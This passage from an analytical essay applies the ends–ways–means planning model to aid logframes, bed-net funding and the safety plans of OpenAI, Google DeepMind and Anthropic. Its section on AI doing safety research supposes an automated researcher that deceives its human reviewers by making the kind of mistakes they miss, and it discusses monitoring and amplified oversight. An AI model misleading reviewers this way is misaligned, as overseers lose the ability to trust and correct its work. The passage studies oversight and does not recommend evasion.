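The firm told planners to check each assumption before starting. If weather records showed too little rain in eight of the past twenty years, they could accept a lower chance of success, add an irrigation system, lower the target or abandon the project. The first three options closely resemble the adjustments that restore balance in Lykke's model. But Lykke's planner looks for a shortage of resources, whereas the rice planners might need to change the plan because of the weather even if they had all the staff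 and money they had asked for.

The logframe also divides responsibility. A project manager is responsible for delivering the outputs, but at higher levels is responsible only for doing what a reasonable person would do. Superiors who approve the logframe also accept its assumptions as sound, so the manager can report a failing assumption without taking all the blame. But this also gives managers a reason to list the hard parts of their job as assumptions. In the rice project, the farmers' willingness to try new methods is listed as an assumption, although persuading them is arguably the purpose of the training.

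### The logic model and the theory of change

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) sets out a simpler chart with five boxes:

- **Resources or inputs:** the money, staff and partners a programme has.
- **Activities:** what it does with them.
- **Outputs:** the direct products, such as the number of classes taught.
- **Outcomes:** changes in the participants' behaviour, knowledge or skills, within about six years.
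- **Impact:** changes in organisations, communities or systems, within about seven to ten years.

Readers follow the boxes from left to right as "if … then" statements. The basic chart has no box for assumptions, although the guide adds one in a more elaborate version. The guide's introductory example, a family's flight from South Carolina to Iowa in the December holidays, lists "holiday weather" among the inputs. A logframe would treat the weather as an assumption, since the family cannot use or control it.

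In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss, who studied evaluation at Harvard, wanted much more detail than a basic logic model gives. She was writing about programmes to improve poor neighbourhoods, which foundations were funding without testing the ideas behind them. She used job training for disadvantaged young people to show what such a test would involve. A basic logic model could list only trainers, classes, trained youths and youths in work, but Weiss listed fifteen steps. Her steps included young people hearing about the training, attending regularly, absorbing what they learn, being hired and staying in the job.

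She also asked what else might explain the problem. The programme assumes that young people are out of work because they lack skills and good work habits. If the real cause is a shortage of jobs, better training will do little to reduce unemployment. At best, the trainees may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

The Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, turned the theory of change into a group exercise. In Anderson's *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, participants start from the long-term goal and work backwards, asking what must exist before the goal can be reached. At this stage they may write only nouns on the map, because people otherwise start listing what they already do. The preconditions must each be necessary and together be sufficient. The group then chooses an indicator and an intervention for each precondition and states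 the assumptions that connect them.

Facilitators tell the group to imagine unlimited power and resources while drawing the map, and ask only later whether the group can afford the interventions. Marion advises officers to work in the same order. People who work this way risk becoming attached to a plan they cannot pay for.

### Where the terms match and where they do not

| Ends–ways–means model | Logframe | Logic model | Theory of change |
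|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Inputs | Resources or inputs | Resources, considered after the map |
| Ways | Inputs, which include activities | Activities | Interventions |
| No separate term | Outputs | Outputs | Often the earliest preconditions |
| Ends | Purpose and goal | Outcomes and impact | Later preconditions and the long-term goal |
| No separate term | Assumptions | Assumptions, in the fuller version | Assumptions |
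| No separate term | Indicators | Indicators, added for evaluation | Indicators |
| Balance among the three | No box | No box | No box |

The most important difference is that the ends–ways–means model doesn't separate outputs from outcomes. In Lykke's Gulf example, keeping the Strait of Hormuz open counts as an end. In a logframe, it would go one row below secure access to oil, and the planner would have to write down what else the oil supply depended on, such as producers who were willing to sell. The extra row can help the planner notice when the military objective doesn't serve the political one, though it doesn't ensure that the two align.

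The logframe and the ends–ways–means model treat levels of command in much the same way. Practical Concepts Incorporated expected each output in a programme manager's logframe to become the purpose in a project manager's logframe, just as one of a president's ways becomes a general's strategy.

Lykke's model is more useful when resources are short. A planner using his stool looks mainly at the mismatch between aims and resources, which none of the other charts shows. The Kellogg Foundation's chain begins with the condition that a programme has access to the resources it needs, so a reader can follow the whole chain without asking whether it does.

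The instructions that go with the tools partly fill this gap. Practical Concepts Incorporated told planners to work down from the goal to the cost, and then back up from the resources available, since they would rarely get all they needed. The firm's training materials, *Project Design & Evaluation Concepts*, also compared the cost of finishing a project with its expected benefit. A purpose worth $1 million with a 50 per cent chance of success has an expected value of $500,000, so the project is marginal if it would cost about that much to complete.

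A theory of change can also expose a shortage of resources if someone writes down the assumption that they are sufficient. The first assumption Weiss found behind the neighbourhood programmes was that about half a million dollars a year could make a significant difference to a community. She pointed out that the War on Poverty, the federal campaign of the 1960s, had spent far more. An officer trained by Lykke would also have doubted that the money was enough.

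### Bed nets in both forms

A charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets shows what each approach reveals. The nets keep mosquitoes away from people while they sleep, and the insecticide kills or repels the insects. In May 2026 GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, approved $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to supply nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving (2026), a large grant-maker, provided $212 million of it. With the estimates in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026), the plan looks like this in Lykke's terms:

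- **Ends:** prevent deaths from malaria, especially among young children.
- **Ways:** give nets to almost every household in mass campaigns between 2027 and 2029.
- **Means:** the $276 million, which buys up to 92 million nets, about $115 million expected from the Global Fund (an international health fund) for distribution, and the staff of the national malaria programme and its partners.

This version quickly shows what the grant is for. Without the grant, 16 of the country's 26 provinces would probably have no mass campaign in those years, so the means would fall far short of the ends. This version also shows a shortage that money alone does not fix. The national programme would have to coordinate 31 campaigns, up from 21 in the previous funding cycle, and the Against Malaria Foundation had not yet managed delivery on its own.

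GiveWell's estimates can also be arranged as a theory of change.

| Step | GiveWell's estimate | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The grant adds to the number of nets | 46 million of the 92 million would not otherwise reach anyone | Other funders spend less because of the grant |
| The nets reach households | About 8 per cent go astray before delivery | Fraud or poor transport takes more of them |
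| Young children sleep under them | 87 per cent do after a campaign, compared with about 25 per cent of children without one | Families store the nets or stop using them |
| The nets keep working | They stay in good condition for about 18 months | The next campaign comes after 30 to 40 months |
| Less malaria means fewer deaths | Malaria contributes to about 56 per cent of deaths under five, and the grant prevents about 67,000 deaths | Malaria causes fewer of the deaths than GiveWell thinks |

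The first version leaves out whether children sleep under the nets. Suppose that only 45 per cent of young children used them after a campaign. The increase over the 25 per cent who would have had a net anyway would drop from 62 percentage points to 20, so the programme would protect about a third as many additional children. The ends, ways and means would still look the same on paper.

A careful planner could still consider whether families would use the nets when asking whether the strategy was suitable. A logic model could also include net use as an outcome, since it is a change in behaviour. A theory of change also requires the planner to explain why families would hang the nets up every night and what might stop them.

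The link between paying for nets and adding to their number is easier to miss. An inventory of means would list 92 million nets as the donors' contribution. But without their grant, the Global Fund would have used its $115 million to buy and deliver nets. With the grant, it can spend that money on delivery alone, so GiveWell counts only half of the nets as additional. GiveWell also worries that other funders may reduce their commitments once it pays for about two thirds of the campaign. This is similar to a military opponent responding to a plan, except that these funders want the same result.

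Researchers can test most of the steps. GiveWell investigated how well the nets prevent malaria, how many children catch it and die from it in each area, and how long the protection lasts. The grant includes $9 million, about 3 per cent of the total, for about 124 surveys to check whether the nets arrive, whether people hang them and whether the nets stay usable.

The research on how long nets last affected the budget. Because many children would have a worn-out net for a year or more before the next campaign, the grant sets aside about $54 million for 12 million more nets in five badly affected provinces, if the national programme and its partners agree. The theory of change made it possible to identify the weak step, and the donors then added means to strengthen it, which is one of Lykke's moves.

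Practical Concepts Incorporated had faced a similar problem in its training materials, which include a logframe for eradicating malaria by spraying houses. The logframe listed ridding the houses of mosquitoes as the intended output, but counting the remaining mosquitoes was impractical, so the firm counted houses sprayed on schedule instead. If the mosquitoes had become resistant to the chemical, the records could still have shown complete success.

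### Forms filled in for funders

The Kansas Children's Cabinet's *Using a Logic Model* (2021) tells applicants that philanthropic funders commonly ask for a logic model with a grant request. USAID instructed its project teams to produce both a theory of change and a logic model for each project's approval document. INTRAC, which trains and advises charities, notes that the logframe was designed for simple projects with an end date, but donors now apply it even to an organisation's core funding.

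Such requirements change planners' incentives. The Kellogg Foundation recommends logic models for finding gaps in a programme's reasoning, and also for marketing the programme and strengthening the case for funding it. These uses conflict because an applicant who admits that half the families may not use their nets has written a better theory of change, but may lose the grant to someone who omits this doubt.

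The best evidence on how organisations use the logframe is *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach* (Bakewell and Garbutt, 2005), a review for Sweden's aid agency. It draws on questionnaires from 18 organisations, including donors, charities and consultancies, and on telephone interviews with some of their staff. Respondents meant three things by the "logical framework approach", or LFA. Some followed it as a formal procedure, some valued it as a way of thinking, with or without the logframe table, and others used it as a label to satisfy donors. One charity described its own planning method and added that "we only call it LFA because the donor requires us to use the LFA".

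An organisation that helped local charities prepare logframes reported that the charities never used them by choice. But one grant-making charity, which got only a minority of its money from donors, used the approach for all its projects. Staff at another were signing up for training because they liked the way of thinking, though they still disliked the table. Managers who had to compare many projects tended to find logframes useful, while people closer to the work were more doubtful.

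Bakewell and Garbutt interviewed only one or two people in each organisation, all at headquarters, so they could not show how common each attitude was. Their anonymous interviews still make it harder to dismiss the complaints as a misunderstanding by a few outsiders, because the people complaining used the tool themselves.

The logframe also tends to become fixed. Planners are supposed to revise it as conditions change, but the Swedish review found that this flexibility is a myth, according to Armstrong's (2010) summary. Organisations also cut back or abandon the consultation that should precede the table, because it takes so long.

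Gasper (1999), in *Evaluating the "Logical Framework Approach"*, names three recurring failures of logical frameworks. In "logic-less frames", someone has fitted an existing project into the boxes without working out how the levels connect. "Lack-frames" leave out important parts of the project, and "lock-frames" prevent staff from changing it. Gasper adds that evaluators who check only whether a project achieved its intended effects by the intended route will miss unintended effects.

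Defenders usually answer that people have misused a sound tool. In *Evaluating the 'logical framework approach' towards learning-oriented development evaluation* (2000), Gasper asked what to make of a tool that regularly needs this defence. His question applies equally to Whitt's defence of the ends–ways–means model. If ordinary users under ordinary pressure keep filling in the boxes without thinking, a designer should take that into account, even if experts can use the boxes well.

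### The evaluators' reply

Evaluators who work with theories of change say that the chart is only a starting point, and they collect evidence on each step to find out which one failed. Weiss noted that even the best job-training programmes raised employment among participants by only about 5 to 10 per cent. A study that measured only employment would show that the effect was small. One that also tracked attendance, learning and job offers could show whether trainees had dropped out or employers had refused to hire them, which are problems that need different remedies.

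Weiss also found that the discussion could be useful before anyone collected data. In her example, a preschool teacher believes in unconditional affection, while her supervisor wants children to earn approval by learning numbers and colours. They could work under the same written goal for years and partly undo each other's work. Asking them to explain how the programme should help children would reveal the disagreement.

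*Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published evaluations to see whether the method worked. At least one had identified unnecessary parts of a programme, and some had found changes between the activities and the final result or shown why a successful pilot was hard to expand. But the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the theory. The review shows that the method can produce useful findings, but six published cases cannot show how often it does, and Weiss had promoted the approach herself.

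The old problem returned as programme theory came into wider use. Rogers wrote in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, ten years after Weiss's 1997 chapter on the subject, that programme theory had become commonplace and that evaluators often used it simplistically. A writer on Oxfam's blog, who had learned to use logframes twenty-five years earlier, complained that donors had replaced them with charts called "program logics". The writer thought these were a step backwards because they did not explain why one level of outcomes should lead to the next.

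### The formula or the institution?

The failures in the two fields look very similar.

| Failure | In military planning | In aid and philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting what is easy to count | Troops and money stand in for progress | Sprayed houses or trained teachers stand in for health or learning |
| Naming a step without explaining it | "Build partner capacity" | An arrow between two boxes |
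| Taking the form for the plan | A senior officer asks for the "ends, ways, means analysis" | A charity writes a logframe because the donor wants one |
| Keeping the plan when conditions change | The objective stays fixed after the enemy responds | Staff treat the logframe as a contract |

This similarity weakens the case against Lykke's formula in particular. Since 1970 the logframe has required the causal explanation that Meiser finds missing from military plans, through its "if … then" links and its assumptions column. Its designers wrote in 1979 that the method was "not just a form to be completed", but aid workers turned it into one. The lack of a causal question on the form therefore cannot explain why aid agencies produce checklists.

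A more likely explanation is that both kinds of institution are large, have to compare many plans, and require a standard document before they approve money or action. Gasper (2000) takes a similar view of aid in *Logical Frameworks*, arguing that the table needs skilled handling and that top-down use has often made its dangers worse. The Swedish review offers some support, since the most superficial uses it describes came from organisations that were satisfying a donor. But organisations that adopt a tool freely probably already like it, so their enthusiasm does not prove that compulsion makes the tool less useful.

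A common format does not always lead to empty answers. GiveWell is also a funder that compares programmes by a standard method, but it has a reason to care whether children use the nets, because that changes its estimate of how much good the grant will do. It estimated that the grant was about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a rough middle range of 5.4 to 20.8. Its minimum for funding was 6 times, so a much lower estimate of net use could have changed its decision. By contrast, many applicants who draw a logic model know that the funder will check whether they have attached one, but not whether it is right.

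The form's contents still matter when someone reads it critically. A reviewer who sees "families will use the nets" in an assumptions column can ask for evidence or pay for a survey. A reviewer given only the programme's ends, ways and means would have to think of asking whether families would use the nets.

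## Applying the model to AI companies' safety plans

An AI company can carry out much of its safety plan without anyone else's agreement. It can give safety researchers more computing power, test a model before releasing it, or postpone training the next one. The ends–ways–means model should suit such a plan, because whoever sets the ends usually controls the means too.

Three published plans cover most of the possibilities. All of them deal with alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They are described below in Lykke's terms.

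| | OpenAI's Superalignment team (2023) | Google DeepMind's technical approach (2025) | Anthropic's delay (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years | Prevent misuse or misalignment of AI from severely harming humanity | Reach a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next model |
| Ways | Build an automated alignment researcher, then have it do the rest | Testing for dangerous capabilities, restricting access, closely supervised training, monitoring | Postpone training and move staff to safety work |
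| Means | 20 per cent of the computing power secured by July 2023 | No amounts given | At least six weeks, and more than 100 additional staff |
| Mismatch | Much less computing power than promised | Impossible to judge from the plan | Safeguards below the standard the company now wants |
| Move | Accepted the risk without saying so, then gave up the team | Narrowed the ends | Added means |

### Superalignment, 2023–24

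OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The team worked on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI admitted it did not know how to steer or control. The Decoder reported that the team aimed to build "the first automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the host described the plan as building a trustworthy, human-level AI researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

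The plan easily passes Lykke's basic check. It had an end with a deadline, a way to reach that end and a specified amount of resources, which is more than most corporate or national strategies have.

OpenAI's promise was less generous than it sounded, because it was for 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", over four years. The Decoder reported this correctly, but Quartz described it as 20 per cent of the company's computing power, which would have been a much bigger promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and its total tripled every year after that. The team's 20 units would make up about 2 per cent of the total by July 2025 and a quarter of 1 per cent by the deadline in July 2027.

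Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received even the computing power it was promised. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", as Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported. Sutskever resigned the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into other research, Goldman (2024) wrote, citing Bloomberg.

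A planner using Lykke's model would have noticed that the team had too few processors, but the team had noticed this too and kept asking for more. Leike and Sutskever had set the ends and ways, while other people allocated the processors. General Shinseki similarly knew before the invasion of Iraq how many more troops were needed, but had no authority to send them. Lykke's model does not record who controls each element, and in the team's case that mattered more than the size of the shortage.

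OpenAI's leaders could have announced a later deadline or a smaller goal when they turned down the team's requests. Instead, they kept the same public goal for ten months while the team was short of resources, which amounts to accepting the risk without telling anyone.

Nobody knew whether 20 per cent would have been enough. The best evidence about the plan's feasibility came from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which the team (Burns and colleagues) published in December 2023. The paper tested whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. A model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, labelled the answers to a set of questions, and the researchers trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed on language tasks at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5,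 well above its supervisor but below its own best. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment gave OpenAI some evidence about whether its chosen way could work, which it could not have got by counting its processors.

### OpenAI's later target

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might "totally fail" to reach these goals. In September 2026 OpenAI said in a post called "Research acceleration" that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

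The 2023 plan also relied on an automated researcher, but one assigned to alignment. An automated AI researcher can just as well work on making models more capable. The researcher was once a way of reaching safe superintelligence and is now an end in its own right, with its own date. Altman described the safety strategy separately, as five layers that run from the model's values to the security of the system around it. A planner comparing the two announcements would want to know how much of the new researcher's time will go to those layers. The old pledge had its faults, but it was clear on this point.

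### DeepMind's detailed ways

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) is almost the reverse of the Superalignment announcement, because nearly all of its roughly 145 pages are about ways. The plan covers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks.

Shah and colleagues divide the dangers into four kinds, and the plan covers only two of them, misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a person directs an AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developers did not intend. The other two kinds are mistakes, which are harms that nobody intended or foresaw, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, companies and AI systems with no single one at fault.

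To prevent misuse, the developer tests each model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. If it finds them, it limits who can use the model, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use and protects the model from theft. The main proposal for preventing misalignment is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people to judge another AI's work. For example, two copies of a model might debate an answer, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, so that a human judge can spot errors too subtle to notice unaided. Developers would then use these better judgements to train the model. Monitoring and limits on access provide a second line of defence in case the training fails.

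Shah and colleagues also state their assumptions, as Miller and Gray asked strategists to do. One is that capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The assumption matters because their approach depends on finding problems in one generation of models and fixing them before the next. They specify that it ties progress to these inputs rather than to calendar time. If AI systems start to do the research, effort could grow so fast that several generations arrive within months.

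This concern has become more pressing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models in late November 2026. In those conditions, the assumption about inputs could still hold while the people who must find and fix the problems run out of time.

The plan gives no figures for time, staff or computing power, which are all means, so a reader cannot carry out Lykke's check. Shah and colleagues could fairly answer that they were writing a research agenda and that budgets belong in internal documents. They did allow for the possibility of having little time by favouring measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They also openly narrowed the ends by setting aside mistakes and structural risks, and said that many of the techniques still needed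 research.

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, is closer to a set of commitments. It defines capability levels at which a model would be dangerous without further protection, and requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that reaches one. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. These rules add triggers for action, but the plan still doesn't specify resources. If a model reaches a dangerous level before the protection is ready, the framework implies a delay, and outsiders cannot estimate how likely that is.

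### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", a remark also quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

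The means are mostly time and people. Constantin reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. A hundred people working for six weeks provide about 11.5 person-years of work, though many will spend part of that time learning a new job. Money was probably not the constraint, because Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its IPO eleven days earlier.

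Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The project calculated that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thought the project's model slightly underestimated the effect.

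The estimate measures a different end from the one Amodei gave for the delay. In six weeks, engineers could make the weights much harder to steal, even if dangerous AI still arrived on the same day as it would have without the delay. Lifland made this clear by introducing the figure as a judgement "from a capabilities delay perspective". Judging the delay by its stated end would require comparing the company's security and the model's alignment in November with those in January.

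The estimate does bear on the end Amodei had set two months earlier. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment. Several forecasts show how far the company's own steps go towards gaining that time.

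| Step | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks without pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
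| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that waiting periods gain so little time because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to impose on every company, would gain only about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI might speed up its development, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. But a rough calculation gives a similar result. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would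 add at most 84 days.

Amodei defended the six weeks by a third measure. He called them "very substantial" because the leading American AI companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. This comparison shows how much ground Anthropic could lose by delaying, but it doesn't measure how much the delay would improve safety. The sacrifice is real if rivals keep training, and 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Even so, the delay could be too short to achieve its purpose.

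Two of Anthropic's ends also conflict. Amodei wants the company to set an example that other companies have to match, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes that the example works better when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. Lykke's stool has a single leg for objectives, so it cannot show that pursuing one objective may undermine another.

Outsiders have practical reasons to doubt the announced pause. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. GiveWell asked a similar question about its bed nets, half of which would have reached people without the grant. Another reader replied that faking such a public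 claim would be risky because an employee might expose it. That risk makes deception less likely, but it does not show how much pretraining Anthropic would otherwise have done.

The other doubt is about how the delay will end, because Anthropic will judge its own progress and extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has already reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This figure is an output, like the count of sprayed houses in the malaria logframe, and one serious remaining flaw could be enough for a skilled thief.

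Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a deeper objection: Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei does offer part of a theory of success when he writes that the danger depends on how developers train, test and protect their models. This suggests that care reduces the risk, but he needs a further reason to think the risk becomes very small. Lifland thinks getting it that low would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a perfectly executed six-week delay would balance ends, ways and means but still leave most of the danger in place.

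### When AI systems do the safety research

Several of these plans rely on AI to do part of the safety work. Superalignment depended on this entirely. Shah and colleagues expected that AI might have to take over more safety tasks if progress accelerated, and said developers could adapt their approach for this, although they did not design it around AI doing safety work. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones.

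Lykke's force developmental strategy also relied on means that did not yet exist. But a navy knows roughly how much a new transport ship will carry, whereas nobody knows how good an automated alignment researcher will be, or whether people will be able to tell.

Suppose such a system produces 1,000 research results a month, of which 100 are sound. Human reviewers approve 90 per cent of the sound results and mistakenly approve 10 per cent of the unsound ones. They would pass 90 of each, so half of the results the company relied on would be wrong. With ten times the computing power, and enough reviewers to keep up, they would pass 900 of each, and the approved work would be no more reliable. If the reviewers instead cut their error rate on unsound work from 10 to 5 per cent, only 45 unsound results would get through, and two thirds of the approved work would be sound.

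The dispute over these plans is therefore largely about how well people can check the work. Leike argued in a 2022 essay, "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach", that evaluating research is easier than producing it, since a reader can follow a proof they could never have found. The argument works best where mistakes show up quickly, as when a computer checks a formal proof or an engineer runs code. The claim that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried is harder to check, because a mistake may appear only after the company has relied on the claim. An AI trying to mislead its reviewers would also try to make the kind of mistake they miss, so Milevski's adversarial logic would apply inside the company's own laboratory.

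Superalignment planned to begin with an automated researcher no more capable than a person. People would have a reasonable chance of checking that system, and it could then help them check a somewhat stronger one. Each step has to succeed for the next to be safe. If a company needed five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence would have a 59 per cent chance. More processors would help only if the company was taking the steps too slowly.

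Speed is also a problem because automated researchers can improve capabilities as well as safety. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment needs five more years of work and dangerous AI is three years away. If automation speeds up both equally, dangerous AI will still arrive before the alignment work is finished.

| Automated researchers speed up | Alignment is ready after | Dangerous AI arrives after |
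|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 years | 3 years |
| Both, by 10 times | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Alignment by 20 times, capabilities by 5 times | 3 months | 7.2 months |

Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally still leaves alignment late, and gives people far less time to notice. The order changes only in the last row, and that depends on how the company divides the researchers' effort. Superalignment's 20 per cent was an attempt to set that division in advance. Anthropic's 14-day wait may help a little in the same way, because during it the company can't use a new model for capabilities research but can use it for alignment and security.

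Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous", and does not think they are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with that help. His objection is partly about missing information, because a forecaster cannot estimate what automated safety research will achieve when the companies have not described the work or how they will check it.

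A company could reduce the uncertainty with trials. It could ask its system to investigate alignment questions that human researchers have already answered in unpublished work, and compare the results. It could also plant errors in research papers and measure how many the reviewers catch. Neither trial would prove that a more capable system was safe to rely on, but each would replace a guess in the example above with a measured rate. The company would also need what Meiser calls a theory of failure. For OpenAI, that would mean saying what it will do if it has a capable automated researcher in March 2028 but cannot tell whether to trust the system's alignment work.

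### Low grades and the case for flexible plans

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators in six areas. Eight independent experts then graded each company in each area from A to F. One area, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for preventing extreme harm from its most advanced systems, along with its research and its monitoring of models.

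Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which was also true in the previous edition in July 2025. One reviewer of that edition said that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe and under control.

The grades are expert opinions, and the institute that chose the experts had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A single letter grade also doesn't distinguish between a company with no plan and one whose plan the reviewers find unconvincing. DeepMind had published its 145-page paper eight months before the December edition, so its low grade almost certainly doesn't mean it had nothing in writing. The grades also came out a year before Anthropic's delay.

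The companies can argue that a fixed plan would be a mistake. Anthropic made the fullest case in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It did not know whether alignment would be easy, hard or practically impossible, so it spread its research over methods suited to different answers and expected to change course as evidence came in. If alignment proved close to impossible, its job would be to warn the world rather than keep trying. A detailed plan written in 2023 would also have been about the wrong systems. In his September essay, Amodei thought a slowdown that year would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria".

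Aid workers' experience supports this. Staff kept working to a planning table that no longer fitted the project, a problem Gasper called a "lock-frame". Similarly, a company that had promised one method a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 might have had good reason to stop providing it. A security plan also loses some of its value once thieves can read it.

But these are mainly reasons for staying flexible about ways. A company can change its research methods every month and still publish how much of its computing power goes to safety, what standard a model has to meet before training starts, and who decides whether the model has met it. Journalists could report OpenAI's shortfall in 2024 only because the company had named a figure. If it had promised "substantial resources" instead, its leaders could have refused the same requests without breaking their promise.

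A flexible company can also easily make its ends, ways and means look balanced by revising the standard until the work already done meets it. Anthropic will be tempted to do this in January, when its researchers are ready to start and its rivals may have spent the six weeks training. It could guard against this by giving its outside evaluators the standard beforehand, even if it kept the security details private, and letting them report whether it had met the standard.

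## AI safety plans that depend on rivals and governments

Lykke's model implicitly assumes that one authority sets the ends and commands the means. This is roughly true inside an army but rarely true of plans to stop superintelligence from causing a worldwide disaster, because the people who write them mostly work outside government. They have expertise, modest budgets and occasional meetings with officials, but their plans require spies, inspectors, export controls and cyberattacks.

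In Lykke's stool model, "means" covers both resources a planner can get and resources that don't exist yet. A general who lists 10,000 troops usually has them or knows whom to ask, but a researcher who lists inspectors with access to every large data centre is listing something Washington and Beijing would first have to agree to create.

Two AI safety plans from 2025 depend on the actions of governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. Neither group sets out its plan as ends, ways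 and means, so the table is a reconstruction.

| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Stop any state from dominating the others through superintelligence or losing control of it, and keep dangerous AI from terrorists | Stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe |
| Ways | Threaten to sabotage rival projects, control chips and model weights, make more chips at home | Limit the scale of training, monitor chips, restrict research |
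| Means | Spies, cyber forces, missiles, export controls, chip factories | Spies, inspectors, police powers, export controls, sanctions |
| Who holds the means | Each government separately, and private companies | The American and Chinese governments, acting together |
| What is missing | A reliable view into rival laboratories | The political will to sign |

### Deterrence by sabotage

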